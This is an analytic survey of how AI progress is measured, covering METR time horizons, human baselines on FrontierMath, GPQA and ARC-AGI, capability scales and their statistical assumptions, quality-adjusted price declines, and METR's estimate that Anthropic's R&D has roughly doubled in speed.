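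The human times were also often rough. For Mock AIME, Kwa, who had taken the real competition four times, estimated how long each question should take in a three-hour exam. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, METR divided the length of each recorded demonstration by 0.72 because people succeeded on only 72% of the tasks. A two-minute demonstration therefore counted as 2.8 minutes.

The low horizons for computer use may reflect a narrow weakness in seeing and pointing, which can stop a model from doing a task that it could otherwise do easily. OSWorld's developers found that 75% of the failures they examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. However, METR doubts that this weakness explains the poor results on WebArena, a test of using websites in which models could read the page as text.

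The levels in the table are now out of date. At a doubling time of two to six months, a horizon would have doubled between 2.7 and 8 times in the 16 months to November 2026, growing by a factor of 6 to 256. The large differences between domains may have lasted longer. In January 2026, Kwa still described visual computer use as 40 to 100 times behind. He also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The same model's horizon on METR's original software tasks was 122 minutes, about 60 times as long.

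Even this range of domains is narrow. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. People also tend to build benchmarks for abilities they expect AI to acquire soon, so the study may have missed the domains where AI is improving most slowly.

### Converting a gap into years

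Exponential growth can close even a 50-fold gap quickly. Fifty-fold growth takes about 5.6 doublings ($\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$). At four months per doubling, a domain that is 50 times behind will reach the leader's present level in about 23 months. Gaps of 40 and 100 times correspond to lags of about 21 and 27 months.

If both domains keep growing at the same rate, this lag stays constant. Suppose the leading domain has a horizon of 100 minutes and the other has one of 2 minutes. After two years, or six doublings, the horizons are 107 hours and 2.1 hours. The difference has grown from 98 minutes to 105 hours, but the ratio is still 50, and the second domain is still about two years behind.

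When two domains grow at different rates, the lag between them depends on which domain's rate is used to measure it. Suppose the leader doubles three times a year and the slower domain 0.6 times a year, as in the self-driving data. If the gap is 50-fold, the leader passed the slower domain's present level 1.9 years ago, but the slower domain needs 9.4 years to reach the leader's present level. By then the leader will be much further ahead, because the ratio between them grows by a factor of about 5 every year. Calling a domain "two years behind" is therefore misleading without checking that it is growing at the leader's pace.

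A lagging domain can also catch up. If its time horizon doubled four times a year and the leader's doubled three times, the 50-fold gap would close in 5.6 years. METR had data on only a few domains with short horizons and could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that a gap of this kind is widening between benchmarks and real work. He found that the horizons implied by METR's trend at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. His benchmark figures are converted from the ECI, not measured directly by METR, so the conversion could account for part of the gap. If the difference in growth rates is real, a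 fixed lag will underestimate how long real work takes to catch up.

### When longer tasks are not harder for AI

All of these calculations assume that the time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty for AI. One commenter on shash42's post gives the example of a calculator. Multiplying two long numbers by hand takes a person much longer than multiplying two short ones, but a calculator does both equally well until the result no longer fits on its display. A calculator's time horizon for multiplication would therefore reveal little about its abilities.

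The slope $\beta$ shows how serious this problem is. At a slope of 0.6, a model with a 100-minute horizon succeeds on 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute ones. At a slope of 0.1, the figures would be 52% and 48%, so a small error in the score would move the estimated horizon by hours. METR excluded a benchmark from its main comparison if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25.

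Questions about videos failed this test because success depended only weakly on video length. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Without correcting for lucky guesses, this corresponds to a slope of only about 0.14. The success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes by METR's extrapolation, but this does not mean that the model had a 17-hour time horizon.

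To check whether long stretches of irrelevant video were hiding a real effect, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.3. Any effect was therefore very small, and there may be none.

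A likely reason is that a question about a long video needs no more reasoning steps than a question about a short one. People can also skip through a video, so its length is not a good measure of how long a person takes to answer. Measured human times might predict difficulty better, but METR found no ready source of them for these questions.

The price of freelance work was no better as a substitute for human completion time. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, higher-priced jobs should usually take longer, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to price. METR found this surprising because the jobs resemble those in benchmarks where human time predicts difficulty, and Kwa wrote in 2026 that he still didn't know why.

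Measured or estimated working time can also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, questions that take people longer were harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but this relation largely disappeared for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR advises reporting the percentage score instead in domains where longer tasks are not harder.

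## How long AI takes to pass through the human range

Time horizons compare AI with people by the length of tasks. Other comparisons use levels of human skill, such as beginner and champion in chess. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, looked up when AI reached such levels in several games and in image recognition, and found intervals between them of 3 to about 50 years. If the interval were about the same in every field, anyone who saw AI reach beginner level in a new field could forecast when it would reach expert level.

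### From beginner to expert in games and images

| Task | Beginner level | Expert level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| ImageNet (naming what a photograph shows) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the clearest scale, because Elo ratings exist for both people and programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes 800 as a beginner's rating and the best human rating as the top of the range. The starting date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to have given no source for it. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997,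 but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. Counting to that match instead would shorten the interval by nine years, to 40.

The evidence for draughts is weaker. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts from Arthur Samuel's program, which appeared on television in 1956 and could reportedly beat novices easily. Because the start date is uncertain, AI Impacts also gives a minimum of 33 years. The interval ends with the program Chinook, which took the world title from Marion Tinsley after six draws, when Tinsley withdrew because of illness. The draws suggest that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but not that it was better.

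*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs, which had no ratings because they rarely played in human tournaments. They were probably better than beginners by 1987, but nobody has established when they passed that level. The date when programs passed the best human players is firmer. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning 89 out of 100 games against the version that beat him.

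The StarCraft interval combines two games and ends below the level of the best players. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates beginner-level AI to the original game's release, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The interval ends with AlphaStar's victory at StarCraft II over a strong professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reports that many observers thought even this match unfair, complaining that AlphaStar could control the game faster and more accurately than any person.

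On ImageNet, a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture shows, and one correct guess is enough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the untrained human level on five people, made up of the researchers and a few friends. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%, or a 19% error rate. The trained level is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on the categories. The network AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network passed the trained level in 2015 with 4.5%.

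The best human score on ImageNet comes from someone with far less training than a chess champion, because people don't practise the task from childhood. If some did, AI might have taken more than three years to pass through the human range.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the same 5.1% error rate but treats it as the *average* human level. It sets the beginner level at about twice that rate and the superhuman level at half. By these definitions, AI took four years to cross the range, from 2013 to 2017, and reached "average" in the same year that, according to AI Impacts, it overtook a trained annotator.

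The same study covers limit hold'em, a form of poker. Programs took 18 years to go from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015. But Polaris, a program developed in 2007, was the first to beat a group of professionals by a statistically convincing margin. By that standard, the interval is only about ten years.

The data for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina, include no beginner level. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, averages the results of 14 ophthalmologists, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, from 1996, caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%, so it found more cases than the doctors but raised more false alarms. In late 2016, a Google system caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, about level with the eight ophthalmologists in that study.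 Johnson says this progress took about ten years, although the dates are twenty years apart.

Matching doctors on a set of photographs also left practical problems to solve. Retinal Physician reports that a system in Thailand matched retina specialists in community screening, but 8% to 39% of the images were not good enough for it to use.

### What the spread does to a rule of thumb

If AI reaches beginner level in a new field in 2026, it would reach expert level in 2029 if it took as long as it did on ImageNet, or in 2075 if it took as long as it did in chess. The five intervals in the table average 28 years, but a forecast based on that average would have been 25 years too late for ImageNet and 21 years too early for chess. Five cases, four of them games, are also too few to show what is typical.

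The time AI takes to reach beginner level is no better a guide to how long it will take to pass through the human range. Chess programs seem to have played like beginners as soon as they could play a complete game, then took another 49 years to pass the best players. Counting from an influential 1998 network, image classifiers took about 14 years to reach the untrained human level, then only three more to pass the trained human level.

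Progress inside the range can also change speed. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program on the Swedish computer rating list in 1984 was rated 1631. If Moravec's figure for 1957 is right, programs had gained 31 points a year until then. At that rate, they would have reached Kasparov's 2851 in about 2024, but they gained 58 points a year after 1984 and got there 18 years sooner. Faster hardware probably helped, since the 1984 program ran on a 4 MHz processor and the program that passed human players in 2005 ran on a 1,200 MHz one.

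The gap between beginners and experts also differs between fields. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The gap between a beginner at 800 and the highest human rating on record, 2882, is more than five times that size. On ImageNet, the trained annotator made a little over a quarter as many errors as the typical untrained person. The two measures use different units, but they suggest that chess took longer partly because the gap was wider, so a long interval doesn't have to mean slow progress.

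All these cases involve systems built for one task, mostly with older methods. Today's general models might cross human ranges faster. Their scores on some recent tests have risen faster, but many of those tests have no human range for comparison.

### Recent scores and their human baselines

The sharpest recent rise was on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best model scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. By then, AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared it saturated, according to the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

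The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that the original had 48 private problems. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem. In June 2026, it corrected 12 problems in the tier and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 41 private problems, and Astra's score corresponds to solving 40 of them.

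About 40% of the original problems were faulty, so the last column shows the early scores with the ECI's correction for benchmark errors. With this correction, the rise is less steep at the end but almost as large.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Score adjusted for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | About 5% | About 8% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 63% |
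| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 97.6% |

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those OpenAI couldn't.

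The fast rise in AI's Tier 4 score, from 5% to 97.6%, can't be compared with the 49 years in chess. The tier has no human baseline, so the scores don't show when AI passed human mathematicians. The problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, so measuring a baseline would be slow and expensive. Beginners would presumably score zero, as would many mathematicians working outside their own fields.

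FrontierMath's easier tiers have a rough human baseline. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts worked in eight teams on 23 problems, with four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19%, and o4-mini, then the best model on the benchmark, solved 22%. Counting a problem as solved if *any* team solved it raises the human score to 35%.

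The competition had a larger share of hard problems than the full benchmark. Reweighting the results to match the full benchmark gives about 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams together. Epoch AI suggests a human baseline of 30% to 50%. But the same reweighting gives o4-mini 37%, and it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the reweighted human scores are probably too high as well. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on these tiers, which is at least close to the top of the suggested range and well above what the average team achieved in an afternoon.

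Competition mathematics for school students gives a clearer comparison. On OTIS Mock AIME, the average student in the training programme that produces the test scored 53%, and the top student scored 93%. The best models went from far below the average student (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7%) to just below the top student (GPT-5, 87%) in 14 months. Models can also be compared with contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who are among the best in the world for their age. Epoch AI notes that unreleased models reached gold-medal scores there in 2025, and that Google's Deep Think solved five of the six problems.

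ARC-AGI-3 also has a human baseline, but a model's score depends heavily on the software used to run it. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. OpenAI reports 99.9% with its own software, which changes two settings.

The human score on the unsolved Erdős problems is zero by construction, because Adamczewski and Bloom left out every problem that a person had already solved. Astra's 3% is therefore higher than any mathematician's score, but the comparison is unfair to people.

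Tests like these may become more common. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a May 2026 article by Greg Burnham, who argues that new reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one of four properties: being text-only, taking little time, being easy to grade, and testing something experts do better than AI. Experts may therefore already trail the models on benchmarks that keep the first three. Human baselines will be more expensive for benchmarks that take much longer.

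### Which people set the baseline

Even with good human data, the date when AI "reaches human level" depends on which humans it is compared with. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Experts in the relevant field scored 81.2%, but another group of experts, whom OpenAI recruited, scored 69.7%. A program that picks answers at random would therefore do about as well as the people from other fields, and a model that scored 75% would beat one group of experts but not the other. By August 2026, the best model had reached 94.6%, above all three groups.

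The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* extends this comparison to many tests. The lab used Ho and colleagues' method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale, and entered groups of people as if they were models. It then extrapolated the trend of the leading models to estimate when they would pass each group.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Estimated capability | When AI passes it |
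|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people outside their field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists with doctoral-level training, or expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Several experts with pooled results | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer | The best individual results | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

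The answer varies by almost five years between rows, even though every row uses the same models and the same trend. These dates apply only to technical and scientific tests. The lab also warns that expert-level scores do not mean a model can replace experts at work.

There is very little data on the upper groups. The top performers are two people, the best player of a game about guessing where photographs were taken and a three-time gold medallist at the mathematical olympiad. Each scored 90% on one test. The forecast has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, which excludes uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. The lab later moved the medallist to the domain experts and reclassified an estimated score from expert level to top high school students.

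"Committee" also means different things on different benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the committee score of 35% counts a problem as solved if any of eight teams solved it, while o4-mini had one attempt. On a test of financial work, the committee score of 79.6% is the rate at which experts agreed with one another.

With all 38 benchmarks included, average people came out as more capable than domain experts, so the lab had to leave out eight to get the groups into a sensible order. Several of the eight were puzzles or common-sense questions that are easy for people but had been hard for AI. The average people had mostly taken the puzzles, which looked very difficult because models did badly on them, while the experts had mostly taken hard science tests. Average people therefore got credit for beating AI at things that nearly everyone can do.

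### People and models on four axes

One number per test-taker can't describe both someone who finds the puzzles easy but has to guess on GPQA and a model with the opposite pattern. At the end of August 2026, the lab therefore published a version with four abilities for each model and each group of people. It resembles factor analysis in using several numbers to explain many scores, but it also estimates how difficult each benchmark is. The expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ has the form

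$$g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's ability on axis $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much that ability counts on the benchmark, $d_b$ is the difficulty, and $g_b$ is the score from guessing. When the weighted abilities add up to the difficulty of a four-option test, the expected score is 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. Because the abilities are added, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities at once, but could not get a stable result.

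The data are very sparse. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six, from which the method has to estimate four abilities. Different sets of axes explained the scores equally well, and repeated runs settled on different ones. The lab added two assumptions to fix this:

- A domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on *every* axis, and a committee is at least as good as its members. Similar rules apply to some of the other groups, but none of them says how large the gaps are.
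- A new model probably improves on the previous one in the same family, by more if a longer time has passed. The data can overrule this.

The runs still disagreed about the axes under the first assumption alone, but agreed once the second was added. The four-axis version also predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single axis did, and most of that improvement remained without the two assumptions. The evidence for more than one axis is therefore stronger than the evidence for these particular four.

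| Axis | Tests that define it | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
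| Legacy question answering | Older tests, such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Below people, but with no recent models tested |

The result for science is the best supported, with a probability of 85% to 95% that models have passed each human group. On the hazardous chemistry test, specialists with doctorates scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this axis. The lab attributes this to the tests, which it says measure recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research. No chemist remembers all of chemistry, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is "PhD-level".

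Humans have largely lost their advantage on puzzles. Average people scored 77% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 60% on the second, while Astra, which came out just after the lab's analysis, scored 98.5% and 95.0%. Science graduates scored 98% on the first version, about the same as Astra. The lab expects models to match domain experts on this axis by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028, but its data include no ARC-AGI scores for either group. The experts' lead comes largely from the assumption that they are at least as good as generalists at everything, and nobody has measured its size.

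The agentic axis has a similar gap. None of the three tests that best define it has a human score in the lab's data, so the human groups' positions depend on a handful of results from other tests. The method is also least stable on this axis. In six of ten runs, the best models were just reaching skilled generalists and would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. In the other four, the human groups were much lower on this axis, and models were about to pass all of them. Those four runs also put the best models below average people on fluid intelligence. Both versions fit the scores equally well, but their crossing dates differ by anything from a few months to years. The six-to-four split doesn't establish a 60% probability for the first version, since it may depend on where the runs started.

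People appear to lead on the legacy axis mostly because the data is old. The eight tests that define the axis most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested by then already scored around 90%. The positions of newer models depend mainly on the assumption that each release improves on the last, so the lab makes no forecast for this axis and suggests running the old tests on current models.

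## What the scales can say about the size and speed of progress

Forecasts that models will match experts by a given year extend a trend line into the future, but whether that line is straight or curved depends on the scale. Models keep the same order on any sensible scale, but the distances between them change. Claims that AI progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down depend on those distances, and there are good reasons to doubt that any current scale measures them accurately.

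### One set of models, three shapes

The table shows four models from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The time horizons come from their conversion formula, $e^{3.69C-4.58}$. The scores are the logistic curve's predictions for an invented test with difficulty 1.97 and slope 4.

| Model | Estimated capability | Time horizon from the formula | Expected score on the invented test |
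|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 50% |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 78% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 94% |

The three columns show the same models on different scales. From one model to the next, the gains are 0.37, 0.31 and 0.37 units of capability, which looks like steady progress. In minutes, they are 11, 31 and 135, which looks like rapid acceleration. In test scores, they are 31, 28 and 16 points, which looks like progress is slowing.

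More test results would not show which column is right. Write $A_m = e^{C_m}$ for a model's capability on a stretched scale, and $E_b = e^{D_b}$ for a benchmark's difficulty. The formula behind the ECI then has two equivalent forms:

$$\sigma(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b]) = \frac{A_m^{\alpha_b}}{A_m^{\alpha_b} + E_b^{\alpha_b}}$$

Both sides predict the same score for every model on every benchmark. A model series that improves linearly on the left, by 0.55 units a year, grows exponentially on the right, by 73% a year. METR's time horizon is a version of the right-hand side, because its formula uses the logarithm of human time where the ECI uses capability.

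The distances between models on the scale depend on the assumption that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scale could be stretched in any way that keeps the models in order and still fit the scores equally well. On a test with a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, because the two are equal in log-odds. Nobody has shown that they are equal gains in ability.

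Treating time horizons in hours as amounts of ability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to hours, this one update would have added more ability than all previous AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale, it accounted for about 1.3 of the roughly 14 doublings since 2019.

A scale can also have meaningful distances between scores and still measure the wrong thing. Words per minute form a ratio scale, but a secretary who types twice as fast is not twice as good a secretary. Similarly, even a perfect scale of success on mathematics questions would not show how much better a model had become at mathematics.

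### Tests that change with the models

AI benchmarks have no fixed points comparable to the freezing point of water, which is the same whichever thermometer people use. This is because designers write new tests with current models in mind, and testers drop old ones when models saturate them.

A change in an index's mix of tests can make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose models gain 2 units a year at multi-step reasoning and 1 unit a year at everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 1.5 units a year. Test designers then become interested in reasoning and write enough tests of it to make up four fifths of the index. The index now rises by 1.8 units a year, which is 20% faster, although the models are improving at the same rates as before.

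A change in how widely the tests' questions vary in difficulty can have a similar effect. If new benchmarks have steeper slopes than old ones, the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score. The ECI's method estimates every benchmark's slope, so in principle it can distinguish gains in ability from differences in test sensitivity. But it assumes that all benchmarks follow the same kind of curve. Where they don't, some of the change in the tests will appear as a change in the models' ability.

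### What the scales can still support

One reply to these objections is that other reasonable curves give the same broad picture. For example, Ho and colleagues' straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted about as well as the logistic curve. Some claims need no curve. The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than that from o3 to GPT-5, because o3 falls between the other two. A long stagnation would also be visible on any scale, since new models would stop beating old ones.

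This reply gives much less support to the claim that progress is *steady*. The logistic curve and the straight line nearly coincide in the middle of the range, where scores are most informative, so their agreement is only weak evidence. The stretched scale above fits exactly as well as the original and turns steady progress into exponential growth.

Another reply is that an hour of human work has a meaning independent of the statistical model. Anyone can check whether a task takes three hours by hiring someone and timing them. This justifies literal statements about the length of tasks, such as "the tasks on which the best model succeeds half the time are four times as long as last year's". It also allows comparisons between the cost of a model and wages for the same tasks.

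A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, and every doubling isn't necessarily equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes were unusually easy. Their time horizons, which allow for this, also predicted results left out of the fit better than the standard ones did. They recommend reading time horizons alongside plots of how human time relates to difficulty for AI, especially as the tests come to include longer tasks.

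### A case where the spacing changes the answer

Someone who only wants to know which model is best can ignore most of this. But the distances matter for measuring how fast AI of a given quality is getting cheaper, which Zhu (2026) studied in *The Price of Intelligence*.

Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, and fitted a regression of the form

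$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\,\theta + \delta_t$$

Here $p$ is the price of a model's text per token (a word or piece of a word), $\theta$ is its capability, $\beta$ is how much more buyers pay for each unit of capability, and $\delta_t$ measures how prices change from month to month at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average posted price rose slightly. The whole fall in the quality-adjusted price therefore came from the rising capability of the models on sale, multiplied by $\beta$. Any distortion in the spacing of $\theta$ directly distorts the estimate of that fall.

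Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on Zhu's scale. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models from different years, and flagged six. Contamination would produce this pattern, though the test can't prove that it was the cause. When Zhu estimated the scale again without the six, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.998), but the price results changed. The table gives the annual fall in log price, with the equivalent percentage, under three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability.

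| How Zhu treated the capability estimates | All ten benchmarks | Without the flagged six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random draws from each model's plausible values | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.17 |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average for models of the same age | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.40 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) | 0.51 |

Zhu chose the method in the first row in advance. Its difference has a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so on that method alone there may have been no change. The differences in the other two rows are clearly above zero. Zhu points out that the first method tends to understate the link between capability and price, which would also hide a change in that link. By two of the three methods, removing the suspect benchmarks cut the estimated rate of price decline by more than half, so the correlation of 0.998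 between the two rankings does not prove that these benchmarks do no harm.

### Sudden breaks and gradual curves

Claims of acceleration would seem to be the most exposed to the choice of scale, but one kind is fairly robust. If $y = f(C)$ is any smooth rescaling of capability, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

If the speed of progress suddenly doubles on one smooth scale, it doubles on all of them, because $f'(C)$ is the same just before and just after the break. But rescaling can straighten out a gradual upward curve, so a gradual acceleration may not appear on every scale.

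In practice, analysts have to average over months or years, and the scale matters again. Ho and colleagues found a break in the frontier trend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. When their formula is used to convert these units to minutes, the gain in the year after the break is 16 times the gain in the year before. Without a break, the second year's gain in minutes would still have been 3.7 times the first year's, because the formula is exponential.

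Ho and colleagues also tested how well their method detects accelerations. They simulated models whose capability suddenly starts to grow faster, generated benchmark scores for them, and checked whether the slope of the fitted trend at least doubled. With moderate noise, the method found a true doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise mattered most, and detection took about four times as long when it rose from half the baseline level to four times that level.

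Even when the simulated progress was perfectly steady, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that progress has really doubled in speed, and that the method always detects a real doubling. A reported acceleration would be correct only about 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation. The simulation also let the benchmarks get harder at a constant rate, so it didn't cover the possibility that test design and model progress change direction at the same time.

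The April 2024 break fell just short of their threshold of 2, but other measures support it. Epoch AI reports a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. It says METR's choice of tasks might have produced the speed-up, and uses the ECI as a check.

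That check is useful but not independent, because the two measures cover many of the same models, use the same kind of curve, and could both have shifted towards the multi-step problems that reasoning models are good at. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts at working code and no outside tools. If so, the speed-up of 2024 was real but uneven, and its size in any index depends on how many of that index's tests resemble what developers were training for.

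### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about a later break at a single company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

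Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The news agency AP (2026) summarised this more broadly, saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

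With so few models, it is also hard to tell a faster rate from a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the data quite well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support a jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

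*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers a different reading. On the public ECI, the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains models by rewarding them for solving problems, and the industry's best models did not speed up twice. Two doublings would have brought the industry to four times its original pace, which the ECI does not show. This reading fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, though differences between the companies' models could also explain that figure.

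METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic but calls this very uncertain. Earlier in 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. He also noted outside estimates that put Mythos on the ECI's existing trend. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

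AECI is only partly independent of the ECI. A set of online notes titled *Epoch AI* describes it as an adaptation of Epoch AI's code, with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The new benchmarks add evidence, but AECI uses the same curve as the ECI, and the new benchmarks come from the company whose progress they measure. For the scale to account for the whole result, it would have to exaggerate recent gains by a factor of 1.9 relative to earlier ones.

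### A measure without test questions

Pretraining loss avoids both the logistic curve and the benchmark designers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. If $p_i$ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 60% has a loss of 0.51. Researchers also use **perplexity**, which is $e^L$, or 2.00 and 1.67 for these two models.

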